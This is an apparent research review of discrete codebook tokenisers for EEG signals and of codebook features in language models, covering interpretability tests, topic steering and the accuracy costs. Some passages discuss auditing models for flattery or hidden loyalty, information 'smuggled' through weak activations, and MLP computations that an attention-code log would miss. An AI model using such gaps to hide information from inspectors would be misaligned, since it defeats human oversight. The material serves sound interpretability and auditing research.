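| Invented counts | Code 5 in seizures | Code 5 at other times | Seizure patches without code 5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 patients | 400 | 100 | 600 | 80% | 40% |
| Patient A | 390 | 90 | 60 | 81% | 87% |
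| The other 19 | 10 | 10 | 540 | 50% | 2% |

Code 5 now seems to mark something that happens in patient A's seizures. This could be an electrical pattern in the brain or patient A clenching their jaw. Checking whether the code's 90 appearances outside seizures coincide with chewing would help tell these apart.

If a seizure detector takes the codes as input, replacing code 5 with another code could show whether the detector relies on code 5. Replacing other, equally common codes would show how much of the change in the detector's output comes from altering the input at all. Neither test can show what code 5 stands for, because a detector might rely heavily on a code that stands for jaw muscle activity.

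### Three codes for epileptic discharges

In *Tokenizing Single-Channel EEG with Time-Frequency Motif Learning*, Pradeepkumar, Piao and colleagues (2025) set out to learn codes for motifs, short patterns that recur with small variations. Their TFM-Tokenizer splits one electrode's signal into one-second windows that start every half second. For each window, it combines the waveform with the strength of each frequency and picks one of 8,192 codes. The researchers train it to reconstruct frequency bands and stretches of time that they have hidden from it. A separate transformer then classifies the recording using only the codes.

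The tokeniser omits the position labels that transformers normally receive, to keep the meaning of each code stable. With a label for each position in the sequence, it seemed to learn different codes for the same motif at different positions. Removing the labels reduced the share of the codebook in use from 12.9% to 9.8% and slightly improved classification.

To see what the codes captured, Pradeepkumar and colleagues used the expert-labelled recordings from LaBraM's event-type test, where three of the six types are epileptic patterns. They found the most frequent codes in a class and examined the waveforms those codes represented. Code 4035 repeatedly coincided with the sharp wave and slow wave that make up a periodic lateralised discharge, a pattern that recurs every second or two. Codes 5096 and 3751 similarly coincided with generalised discharges.

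The published figure shows three samples from each of the two classes. The three named codes are among roughly 800 that the tokeniser used on this dataset, and the researchers call the analysis small-scale and qualitative. They don't report precision or recall for any of the three codes, or ratings of the waveforms by experts who didn't know which code or class they came from. They also don't report replacing code 4035 to see whether the classifier stops detecting the discharge, although their design would allow it. They found that a large or shifted pattern could fall across two windows and get two codes, as if it were two separate events.

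One of two broader tests on the vocabulary measured what share of the codes in each class appeared in no other class. The geometric mean across the six classes was 2.1%, compared with 0.03% for LaBraM's tokeniser. This is a large relative improvement, but it suggests that most codes in a typical class also occur in others. The measure also favours rare codes, because a code that appears only once can belong to only one class.

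The other test matched each recording segment to the one with the most similar set of codes. The two segments belonged to the same class nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally common classes. Together, the codes therefore carry information about event types. Some matches may have come from the same patient, though, because the description of the test includes no step to exclude them.

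### Codes for sleep waves

In *CodeBrain*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing EEG foundation models produce representations that clinicians can't interpret. Their model, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is meant to fix this with two codebooks of 4,096 codes each. Both codebooks receive the same vector for each one-second patch of EEG. One decoder rebuilds the patch's waveform from its code in the first codebook, and another rebuilds its frequency spectrum from its code in the second. Two patches can therefore share a spectrum code but differ in waveform. The two codes allow about 16.8 million combinations, or 24 bits per patch.

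Ma and colleagues interpreted the codes using sleep data, for which scoring manuals define the waves that mark each stage. Light sleep (stage N2) has spindles, which are bursts at 11 to 16 waves a second, and K-complexes, which are single large waves. Deep sleep (stage N3) has slow waves. The researchers looked for codes that appeared mostly in one stage, selected the most frequent of these, and estimated how often the expected feature was present.

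| Codebook | Feature that the code was matched to | Share of the code's patches with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Peak in the spindle range | 15.4% |
| Spectrum | Dominant slow frequencies | 18.3% |
| Waveform | K-complex | 5.3% |
| Waveform | Spindle | 7.0% |
| Waveform | Slow wave | 40.4% |

These percentages measure precision, and most are low. More than four out of five patches with the code for a spindle-range peak had no clear peak. Ma and colleagues say the rates for K-complexes and spindles agree with clinical expectations, but this agreement is a problem for their interpretation. They cite a normal rate of two to five spindles a minute in N2. If each spindle fell within one patch, 3% to 8% of N2 patches would contain one. A code that marked N2 patches whether or not they contained a spindle could therefore also reach 7.0% precision.

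The K-complex code does somewhat better. K-complexes normally occur once or twice a minute, so 1.7% to 3.3% of patches would contain one, or up to twice that if every wave straddled two patches. The slow-wave code's 40.4% is well above the 20% minimum that scorers require for deep sleep, but it would need to be compared with the average for all deep-sleep patches.

The examples also come from very little data. The sleep dataset has ten people: eight for training, one for validation and one for testing. Ma and colleagues chose the spectrum codes from their activity in the test set, which is one person's sleep. They don't report how many of that person's spindles or slow waves received the matching code, so recall is unknown. They also don't describe experts judging the patches blind.

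Across the whole vocabulary, 54.7% of the combined codes appeared in only one sleep stage on this dataset, a far higher share than for either codebook alone. But this figure probably counts pairs of codes. Because the patches are split among so many possible pairs, each pair is rarer and so more likely to appear in only one stage by chance, as with TFM-Tokenizer.

### Removing the tokeniser or masking half the codes

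Ma and colleagues also tested what the codebooks contribute to sleep scoring. In one run, they removed the tokeniser and pretrained the main network to reconstruct the raw signal. In another, they pretrained with a single placeholder in place of all the codes in the most-used half of the vocabulary, as measured on the sleep data. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

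| Pretraining | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both codebooks | 0.767 | 78.6% |
| No tokeniser | 0.750 | 77.6% |
| Most-used half of the codes masked | 0.743 | 76.9% |

The codebooks helped only slightly. The most-used half of a vocabulary accounts for at least half of all uses, and usually far more, so the masked run must have hidden much of what the network was supposed to learn, yet accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. In separate runs with a single codebook for waveforms, spectra or both together, kappa was between 0.731 and 0.740, slightly below the run with no tokeniser. Each result averages five runs, but all of them test on the same person, so they can't show how much the differences would vary between people.

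Masking half the vocabulary also can't show what any particular code does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't suggest that specific interpretable codes determine the results. As in LaBraM, the codes are only training targets, so changing the spindle code in a new recording would have no effect on the finished model. A closer test would be to mask only the spindle code during pretraining, then check whether the model makes more mistakes on N2 than it does after masking another equally common code.

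### Well-used codes without names

In *Neural Codecs as Biosignal Tokenizers*, Avramidis, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary of BioCodec, the tokeniser that BrainCodes later used. They list semantics among their analyses, but they measured properties of the codebooks as a whole and didn't match any individual code to a spike, a sleep wave or an eye movement.

The first measure was code usage. Across 10,000 recording segments, BioCodec used all 256 codes in each of its six stages, and used them fairly evenly. The lowest reported entropy corresponds to a perplexity of about 164. This rules out codebook collapse but doesn't show that the codes mean anything, since a tokeniser that assigned codes at random would use them even more evenly.

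The second was spatial coherence. BioCodec processes each electrode separately, so Avramidis and colleagues tested whether electrodes with similar signals also get similar codes. For each segment, they calculated the correlation between every pair of electrodes, both in the EEG and in the code vectors, and compared the two sets. On a scale where 1 means that both sets rank the pairs in the same order, the agreement was 0.49 for the first stage and fell to 0.27 for the sixth. The codes preserve some of the relationships between electrodes, especially in the early stages.

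They also altered the input and counted how many codes changed. With mild noise, about four in five codes stayed the same, but making the signal 20% stronger or weaker changed more than half of them, even in the first stage. This is a serious problem for labelling the codes, because a looser electrode or a thicker skull can change the signal's strength without any change in the underlying brain activity. The same rhythm could therefore get different codes in different people. Microstate labels avoid this problem because they are assigned by correlation, which ignores overall strength. Avramidis and colleagues suggest varying the signal's strength during training, among other remedies.

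In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on only some of the stages. On the event-type test, the first two stages gave 65.1% balanced accuracy, about the same as the 64.8% from all six. The last two stages alone reached 61.0%, even though they code only small leftovers. Information about the events seems to be spread over many codes, so any single code is less likely to stand for a seizure pattern by itself.

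### People, electrodes and artefacts

Across the three learned vocabularies, the evidence for individual meanings comes to eight codes.

| Tokeniser | Codes available | Codes matched to a named event or rhythm | Closest thing to changing a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFM-Tokenizer | 8,192 | 3 | None reported |
| CodeBrain | 8,192 in two codebooks | 5 | Masking half the codes in pretraining |
| BioCodec | 1,536 in six stages | 0 | Leaving out whole stages and retraining |

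All eight matches are correlations, and the researchers selected each code because it was frequent in the class they wanted to explain. A fairer test would choose codes at random, or assign labels using one group of people and measure their precision and recall on another. Tamkin and colleagues measured the precision of codes in language models, where they could count every appearance of a pattern in the text.

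None of the eight matches comes with a check that the code isn't tracking something else. It might track the person, as some learned MEG tokens do well enough to identify individuals. It might also track the electrode, because signals differ across the scalp and the input to TFM-Tokenizer and BioCodec doesn't include where a signal was recorded. For example, signals from eye movements are strongest near the forehead, so a code for them could look like a code for frontal brain activity. Counting how often each code appears for each person and electrode would expose many of these cases without new recordings.

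Artefacts are harder to rule out because they often accompany the event, as muscle activity does in many seizures. Altering the input, as EEG-FM-Audit does, can show that a model depends on one scalp region or frequency band, but not which code carries that information. Replacing one code at a time in TFM-Tokenizer or BrainCodes would be a more direct test.

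## Language models trained with a codebook at every layer

Tamkin and colleagues replaced codes inside transformers to see what changed, a test still missing for brain-signal codes. They inserted codebooks throughout the layers of trained models and trained the models further, so that the layers had to pass on their results as codes, which they call codebook features. On a toy problem, many of the codes had a clear meaning, and replacing them changed the model's predictions as expected. On ordinary text, the researchers could steer a model towards a topic. But many codes in their larger model had no obvious meaning, and the codebooks made that model noticeably worse at predicting text.

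### Codes in place of each layer's output

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head gets its own codebook. The codebook quantises the head's output before a matrix projects it into the residual stream. Each MLP block gets one codebook, which quantises the block's output before it is added to the stream. The stream stays continuous because deep networks train better with an uninterrupted path through their layers.

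Each quantiser picks the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to its input and adds them without weights, so each code is either on or off. A codebook contains 10,000 codes by default, and k ranges from 1 to 128 in the experiments.

If every attention head and MLP has a codebook, the residual stream at any position is the token's starting vector plus a fixed contribution from each active code. Someone with the token, the list of active codes and the model's weights could rebuild the stream exactly.

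The training loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(Σ c_i, sg[a])

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second term, with weight λ = 1, is the mean squared error between the activation a and the sum of the chosen codes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes could keep growing and make training unstable. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the second term update only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that letting it update the network as well damaged the network's abilities, so their loss has no equivalent of the VQ-VAE's commitment loss. The network learns to work with the codes only through the prediction loss, whose gradients pass through the lookup by the straight-through method.

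They also tested whether the network had to change at all. The table covers three models with codebooks on their attention heads: a one-layer model of children's stories, a 24-layer model of Wikipedia articles and a four-layer model of a number puzzle. It shows the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the text models and the percentage of valid moves for the puzzle model.

| Training | Stories | Wikipedia | Puzzle |
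|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, fine-tuned with its codebooks | 57.9 | 46.2 | 96.4 |
| Untrained network, trained with its codebooks | 55.7 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Frozen network, codebooks trained with the original loss | 47.1 | 31.2 | 58.5 |
| Frozen network, codebooks trained only to reconstruct activations | 51.7 | 28.4 | 43.4 |

Freezing the network gave much worse results in every case. A frozen layer was trained on exact vectors, which codes can only approximate. In a deep network, the errors also accumulate from layer to layer, which may be why performance fell more in the 24-layer model than in the one-layer model. Fine-tuning lets each layer learn to produce outputs that the codes can represent. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly for each version, so the measured gaps may be somewhat too large.

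This method requires fine-tuning, which limits what an auditor could learn from it. The codes describe the fine-tuned network, which may not have kept every hidden behaviour of the original. The log of codes would describe the product people use only if the developer released the codebook version itself.

### A machine with 100 states and too few neurons

The number puzzle tests whether codes can separate features that the network stores in superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes superposition as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A layer with two neurons could represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features rarely occur together,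 later layers can detect which one is present. But at least one neuron would respond to all three, so a person watching that neuron couldn't tell them apart.

The puzzle is a finite state machine, a system that moves among a fixed set of states. It has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each leads to ten others with equal probability. The transformer receives a run of 64 states as single digits, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, it has to combine digits into states and learn which states can follow each one. The transformer has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP block, and its vectors contain 128 numbers.

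The researchers looked most closely at the version with codebooks on both heads and MLPs and k = 1. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that fire on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in one of these layers fires on the 0 of state 40. Other codes fire on a particular digit after a particular state, and 686 such combinations can occur. Each layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each of these features to have its own.

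Each state code was treated as a detector for its state and compared with the best single neuron, whose threshold was set to match the code's recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the neurons. This is strong evidence that the codes separated the states, but single neurons are a weak baseline. If the network stores states in superposition, a weighted combination of neurons should detect them better than any one neuron does.

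The intervention provides better evidence. For 500 random transitions, the researchers replaced the active code with one for a different state, recomputed the rest of the network, and measured how far the model's predictions were from those for the new state. Replacing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions most of the way to those for the new state. Replacing the codes for a state plus a digit made the two sets of predictions almost identical. These codes therefore affect the model's predictions in the way their labels suggest.

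Replacing the code in only one MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The network stores the state in several MLP layers at once, so an inspector who changed one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that the code hardly mattered.

In later layers, several states often shared a code, usually because similar digits could follow them. These codes seem to describe the coming prediction more than the current state. Some codes in the attention heads fired on all states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although those states have nothing else in common. Others followed no pattern the researchers could find.

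### The size of the record

The four layers contain 16 heads and four MLP blocks, so the model has 20 codebooks. Recording one code from each codebook for a token takes at most 20 × log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 266. Without codebooks, the same outputs would be 1,024 numbers, which take 16,384 bits at 16 bits each.

The real record is even smaller because most codes went unused. In a test on 10,240 sequences, Tamkin and colleagues counted the active codes in each codebook, and their counts add up to 13,855 out of 200,000. The first MLP codebook used only 11 codes, which mostly identified the current digit. Counting only active codes lowers the limit to about 167 bits per token. The unused codes may still have helped during training, since models that started with fewer codes were less accurate.

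Identifying one of 100 states takes 6.6 bits, so the record is still about 25 times larger than the main fact it needs to hold. A complete key would have nearly 14,000 entries, although the machine can be described by listing its 100 states and their successors. Codes made individual features easier to find, but the network's workings remained far more complex than the problem.

### Readable and unreadable codes in ordinary text

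For natural language, the researchers used two existing models. One has 21 million parameters in a single layer and writes short children's stories in the style of the TinyStories dataset. The other, Pythia, has 410 million parameters in 24 layers, and they fine-tuned it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the versions whose codes they interpreted, only the attention heads have codebooks, with k = 8.

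The researchers found codes for months after a preposition, names that start with B, units of area and years in the 2000s. The story model has codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. To test some of the simpler codes, the researchers wrote text-matching rules, such as one that finds every four-digit year starting with 2, and measured how often each code fired on a match. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons with the same recall.

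This test probably favours codes, because the researchers first picked codes that looked meaningful and then wrote rules to fit them. They acknowledge this possible bias. The test left out any neuron that cleanly detects something else. More recent work is also more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

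The test also can't show what share of the vocabulary is readable, because it starts from codes that already seem readable. Tamkin and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that most codes in single-layer models had an understandable meaning but many in larger models did not. In a post for Stanford's AI lab, they leave open whether more human effort would make the remaining codes understandable or whether training needs to improve. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, criticise the work for relying mainly on qualitative judgements of readability. The precision tests partly address this criticism, but they cover a known set of features only for the state machine.

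A meaningful code may fire on an unexpected word. In the story model, the code for fighting can fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" right beside it. The researchers suspect that the network stores information at nearby positions and uses attention to retrieve it later. An inspector who labelled this code using only the words it fired on might mistake it for a grammar code. Checking the log only where "quarrel" appears would also miss the code, so labels have to be based on whole passages.

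Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) give a more pessimistic picture of learned codes in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They studied a game-playing agent that predicts what will happen next in Crafter, a survival game. The agent converts each image of the game into codes from a codebook of 512. The researchers found the parts of the images most closely linked to each code and measured how alike those parts were. A handful of codes consistently marked things such as grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but for most codes, the image parts were barely more alike than parts chosen at random.

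They think this happened because the agent only has to rebuild the whole image from all its codes together, so nothing encourages it to give each object a code. The similarity measure came from a network trained on photographs, so it may work poorly on game graphics. But their explanation may also apply to codebook features, because their loss, like the VQ-VAE's, has no term that rewards readable codes.

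### Steering a model by switching codes on

If a code stands for football, switching it on should make the model write about football. To find topic codes, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens in a passage, then checked by hand that these codes also fired in other passages on the same topic. They then switched the codes on at every token of the prompt and of the model's output.

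They tried two strengths. In the gentler version, each of a head's topic codes replaces one of the eight codes the head has chosen, starting with the least similar. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replace all eight. The table gives the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No steering | Gentler version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
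| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Video games | 2.5 | 55 | 75 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| Songs | 20 | 32.5 | 85 |

The gentler version has a large effect for such a small change. The football intervention replaced 18 of the 3,072 codes active at each token across the model's 384 attention heads. In the story model, the gentler version raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. In the later conference version of the paper, presented at ICML in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues add that codes can steer the gender of pronouns.

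The stronger version is harder to interpret. The quantiser always picks eight different codes, so a head could never output eight copies of the same code in normal use. Logs would therefore never contain this state, and the intervention's effect may be larger than any effect the code has in practice.

The scoring was also loose. A text counted as mentioning video games if it contained "game", and as mentioning football if it contained "player" or "league", among other words. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. The results include no comparison with switching on the same number of unrelated codes. Still, increases this large on every topic are unlikely to be due to chance.

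Steering can introduce a topic without producing sensible text. With football codes switched on, the model moved abruptly from a prompt about a war to an American football league in 1946. The researchers say the steered children's stories were often incoherent. They tested only topics, leaving style, sentiment and logical flow for later work. Someone auditing a model for flattery or hidden loyalty would need codes for behaviour, which may be harder to find because they need not be active in most of a passage.

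### What more codes buy, and what they cost

The state machine results show how much accuracy a model can lose at the most readable setting. The table gives the share of valid transitions when the model generates its own sequences. The last column gives the maximum number of bits per token that all the codebooks together could pass on, calculated from k and the codebook sizes.

| Where the codebooks are | k | Codes in each | Valid transitions | Maximum bits per token |
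|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.77% | – |
| Heads only | 1 | 2,000 | 96.39% | 175 |
| Heads and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 63.65% | 266 |
| Heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 76.32% | 785 |
| Heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 91.53% | 3,690 |
| Heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 95.82% | 22,200 |

The model with the clean state codes made valid transitions only 63.65% of the time. Yet its accuracy at predicting the next digit was only slightly lower than without codebooks, at 45.27% compared with 46.36%. Even a perfect model would often guess wrong, because ten successors are equally likely. A developer who checked only average prediction scores could therefore miss the loss of a specific skill.

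Raising k to 128 recovers almost all the accuracy but leaves little of the bottleneck. The codes can then carry up to about 22,200 bits, more than the 16,384 bits needed to store the original outputs as 16-bit numbers. The record would also list 2,560 codes for every digit instead of 20.

The Wikipedia model shows a similar trade-off. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

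| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Active codes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% | – |
| 410M, heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% | 24,576 |
| 410M, heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% | 3,072 |
| 410M, MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% | 2,400 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% | – |

With k = 8, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from about 9.0% to 6.5%, which makes the 410M-parameter model about as good as an ordinary 160M-parameter one. Raising k to 64 recovers a little over half of the lost performance but uses eight times as many codes. The log for a 1,000-token answer would then have nearly 25 million entries.

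The MLP codebooks did worse, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook, lowered the loss to 2.57. But each code then describes only one piece of the vector, as in product quantisation.

Adding codebooks hurt the small story model's performance less. Its loss was 1.66 with codebooks on its attention heads at k = 8 and 1.57 with codebooks on its MLP at k = 100. Both are lower than the original model's loss of 1.82, but the gain came from the additional training, since fine-tuning the original on the same stories without codebooks also gave 1.57.

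In a summary for FAR AI, a research organisation, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when a bottleneck cuts the information in an activation more than a hundredfold. The accuracy figure fits the 410M model with k = 8 if it means percentage points. The information in that model falls only about elevenfold, because eight codes, which carry 91 bits, replace the output of one attention head, which has 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits. The hundredfold figure matches a comparison in the paper between eight codes and a vector of 1,024 numbers, which takes 16,384 bits.

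Nobody has measured how readability changes as k rises. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted codes at k = 1 in the state machine and k = 8 in the language models, but their most accurate versions generally have a much higher k. Those versions may be harder to read because a network with more codes active at once can express a feature through a combination of codes. In their example, codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness and codes 1 and 3 together mean cars, so code 1 has no meaning by itself. They argue that choosing codes by cosine similarity makes elaborate combinations difficult, but they did not test this.

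Adding codebooks to the 410M model also cut the number of tokens it generated per second by 69%, or by 51% with software that speeds up the search for similar codes.

### What a log of attention codes leaves out

Both language models that the researchers steered have codebooks only on their attention heads. The main results don't include a language model with codebooks on both attention heads and MLPs, so it is unknown how much a full record would reduce performance on ordinary text.

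Only attention moves information between positions, so if every attention head has a codebook, any information a position receives from other positions must arrive as codes. This is a strength for auditing, because a hidden fact about an earlier part of the conversation could not reach the current word without passing through these codes.

The log does not record what the MLPs do with that information. Suppose the codes at one position indicate that the user wrote the essay being discussed and sounds anxious. An MLP could combine these facts into a tendency to praise the essay. The log would contain both facts but not the tendency, unless a head later passed it to another position. In principle, the token and its codes still determine everything the MLPs compute at that position, but an inspector would have to run and interpret the MLPs to find out what they computed.

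The omission could be serious. In the state-machine model with codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLPs, replacing the MLP codes changed the predictions far more than replacing all the attention codes did. Quantising only the heads also barely reduced that model's accuracy, perhaps because the continuous MLPs could still do most of the computation. A log of only the MLP codes would be incomplete too, since the heads could carry unrecorded information between positions.

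### On-or-off codes and graded directions

The main alternative to codebooks is dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Tamkin and colleagues describe codebook features as points and dictionary features as directions. A code is either present or absent, whereas a direction can also vary in strength.

They argue that a feature's strength is hard to interpret. A strength of 0.52 could represent moderate confidence that the feature is present, or certainty that it is present but weak. One direction can also hold several features. For example, a later layer could compute x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from a strength x. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so the layer can treat low, medium and high strengths as three different signals.

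Their other concern is smuggling, the use of very low strengths to carry important information. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 pushed most feature strengths towards zero but did not always reach it, whereas a code that is off contributes nothing. Many newer sparse autoencoders set all but the k strongest features to zero, which removes part of the codebook's advantage, but the remaining features still have graded strengths.

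In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of removing those gradations. They trained sparse autoencoders and related tools on small language models, forcing each feature to be either 0 or 1. They then had a language model explain each feature and predict from the explanation where the feature would fire. The on-or-off features were easier to explain when every feature counted equally, but some of them fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. When features were weighted by how often they fired, the graded ones scored slightly better.

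Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. They applied their tools to models that were not trained to use codes, so the same may not happen with codebook features. However, the story model also has a few codes that fire extremely often and many that hardly ever fire. An inspector should check what information the frequent codes carry before concluding that on-or-off codes prevent a model from carrying hidden information.

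The researchers acknowledge drawbacks of their approach. A single code may cover several features, as happened in the later layers of the state machine. Codes also seem badly suited to matters of degree, such as how positive a review is, although a network could use several codes for different levels. Dictionary learning also has the advantage that it usually leaves the original network unchanged, so its findings apply to the model people actually use.

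### Larger models since 2023

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of codebook features or a larger language model with learned on-or-off codes at every layer. The findings about language therefore rest on two small models from one research group.

The time and memory needed for training are a likely reason. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) found that transformers with a large, learned top-k bottleneck at every layer trained 3 to 16 times slower than ordinary ones, and the largest version ran out of memory. Their design, the ParityTransformer, avoids storing a large codebook by calculating each feature's direction from its index number. It also searches the features in a hierarchy instead of comparing the activation with all of them.

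The researchers trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that an ordinary transformer of the same size reached with 3 billion. Including the slower processing, they estimate that training a model with readable internals this way takes 8 to 14 times as much compute, even though the method was built for efficiency.

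The ParityTransformer is related to codebook features, but its features have graded strengths, and its bottlenecks restrict what enters each MLP while attention still uses continuous vectors. Building the features into the model improved control over its behaviour, since altering an answer on standard causal tests required changing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders fitted to an ordinary transformer. But its features scored lower on automated explanations of their meaning, at 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

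A ParityTransformer feature can have a positive or negative strength. Mack and colleagues found that the two signs of one feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they had to count each sign as a separate feature before interpreting it. This finding supports the argument for codes as points.

Much larger models now contain learned codebooks, but for other purposes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that learns to predict both the next token and a "concept" summarising several upcoming tokens. It reached the final training loss of a comparable 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, after 51.3% of the training data. A codebook defines the possible concepts, but the model passes on a weighted average of codes and adds it to continuous token vectors. A log of its most likely concepts would therefore leave out much of what influences its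 answers. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), the codes stand for steps of written reasoning and are meant to be interpretable, but they do not replace the outputs of the model's layers.

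## Codebooks fitted to a finished model's activations

Tamkin and colleagues had to retrain a model before they could read its codes, but other researchers leave the model unchanged. They run it on a collection of texts, save the activations from one or more layers, and train a vector quantiser on those activations. To inspect a new text, they run the model on it and look up the code nearest to each activation. The codes never go back into the model, so its answers stay the same.

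The model would therefore lose no performance. However, it was not trained to work in codes, and its later layers still receive the full activations.

### Codes for a name puzzle

In 2024, a researcher tried this over a few days on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should predict "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had identified which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task, so the researcher could check the codes against those findings.

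The researcher saved activations from 1,000 prompts, half of them examples of the task. Each prompt gave 13 vectors of 768 numbers, one for the input and one for each of the 12 layers. The quantiser turned these vectors into a sequence of 13 codes. The researcher then trained a decision tree, which classifies through a series of yes-or-no questions, to find the codes that best separated the two classes of prompt. Using at most six questions per prompt, the tree classified every test prompt correctly.

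The task was too easy. The researcher converted a common final-layer code back into a vector, and the ten words that vector made most likely were all names. The code seemed to mean only that a name should come next. A straight line also separated the classes in a standard two-dimensional plot of the final-layer activations, so a simple classifier might have done as well without codes.

A second version used a harder contrast, in which a third name replaced the repeated one. It quantised each attention and MLP block's output separately, using only 32 codes. A tree with up to five questions was right 89% of the time, and its most useful code came from attention layer 8. Earlier work had found heads in that layer that steer the model away from the repeated name. Layer 8 also had the largest effect on the answer when the researcher swapped attention outputs between prompts. The same kind of search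 on the original activations, rather than the codes, matched the earlier findings less well.

The codes had therefore pointed to a layer that matters for the task. But swapping a layer's whole output doesn't test any single code, and the researcher had not yet found a way to isolate one.

### Weighted directions and split concepts

The more common tool for interpreting saved activations is the sparse autoencoder. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write its training loss in roughly this form:

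L = ‖x − D f‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f), where f = ReLU(E x)

The matrix E maps the activation x to a strength for each feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of D is a learned direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to reconstruct x. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, training uses a smoother penalty because a count has no useful gradient.

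The four-code example from earlier shows how a sparse autoencoder differs from a codebook. The quantiser replaced (0.8, 0.3) with (1, 0), which left a squared error of 0.13. A sparse autoencoder with the same four vectors as directions could write it as 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1), with no error. The penalty would make the strengths slightly too low, but the result would still be much closer to the original than a single code.

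A sparse autoencoder can also record several facts about one word at once. If a word is French, sarcastic and about football, three features can be active together, whereas a single code has to represent the whole combination or omit part of it.

A codebook gives a simpler record because an inspector doesn't have to decide how strong a feature must be to matter. Garg, Yu and Sajjad also object in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* that sparse autoencoders can split one idea into an unknown number of features. Positive sentiment might become separate features for "great", "awesome" and "superb", which a researcher then has to recombine by hand.

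### From a lower layer to a higher one

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed CLVQ-VAE to get one code per idea. It takes the activations of one layer and predicts those four layers later. Much of the residual stream passes from layer to layer unchanged, and they hope that predicting a later layer will merge these repeated features into clearer codes.

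The encoder mixes each activation with a learned transformation of it, which makes up at most half of the result. The quantiser has 400 codes. During training, it picks randomly among the five nearest, with probabilities proportional to exp(−d²/τ), where d is the distance to the code and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly it favours closer codes. This should keep more codes in use, but the effect was small. Perplexity was 211 with sampling and 207 when the quantiser always took the nearest code.

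Garg and colleagues tested four models on three tasks, making 12 combinations. They fine-tuned the two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, for each task, and used only prompts with the two larger ones, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, whether an online comment was toxic, and which of four topics a news story belonged to.

Their faithfulness test asks whether the codes capture something important to the classification. For each text, they find the word with the most influence on the model's answer and look up its code c. They then remove the code's direction from x, a vector that represents the whole text:

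x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

A probe, a small classifier trained on the original vectors, then classifies the altered ones. If the code was important, the probe's accuracy should fall. The table shows the percentage fall for film reviews.

| Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 28.6 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Codebook, one layer | 92.8 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 29.6 |
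| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 74.7 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
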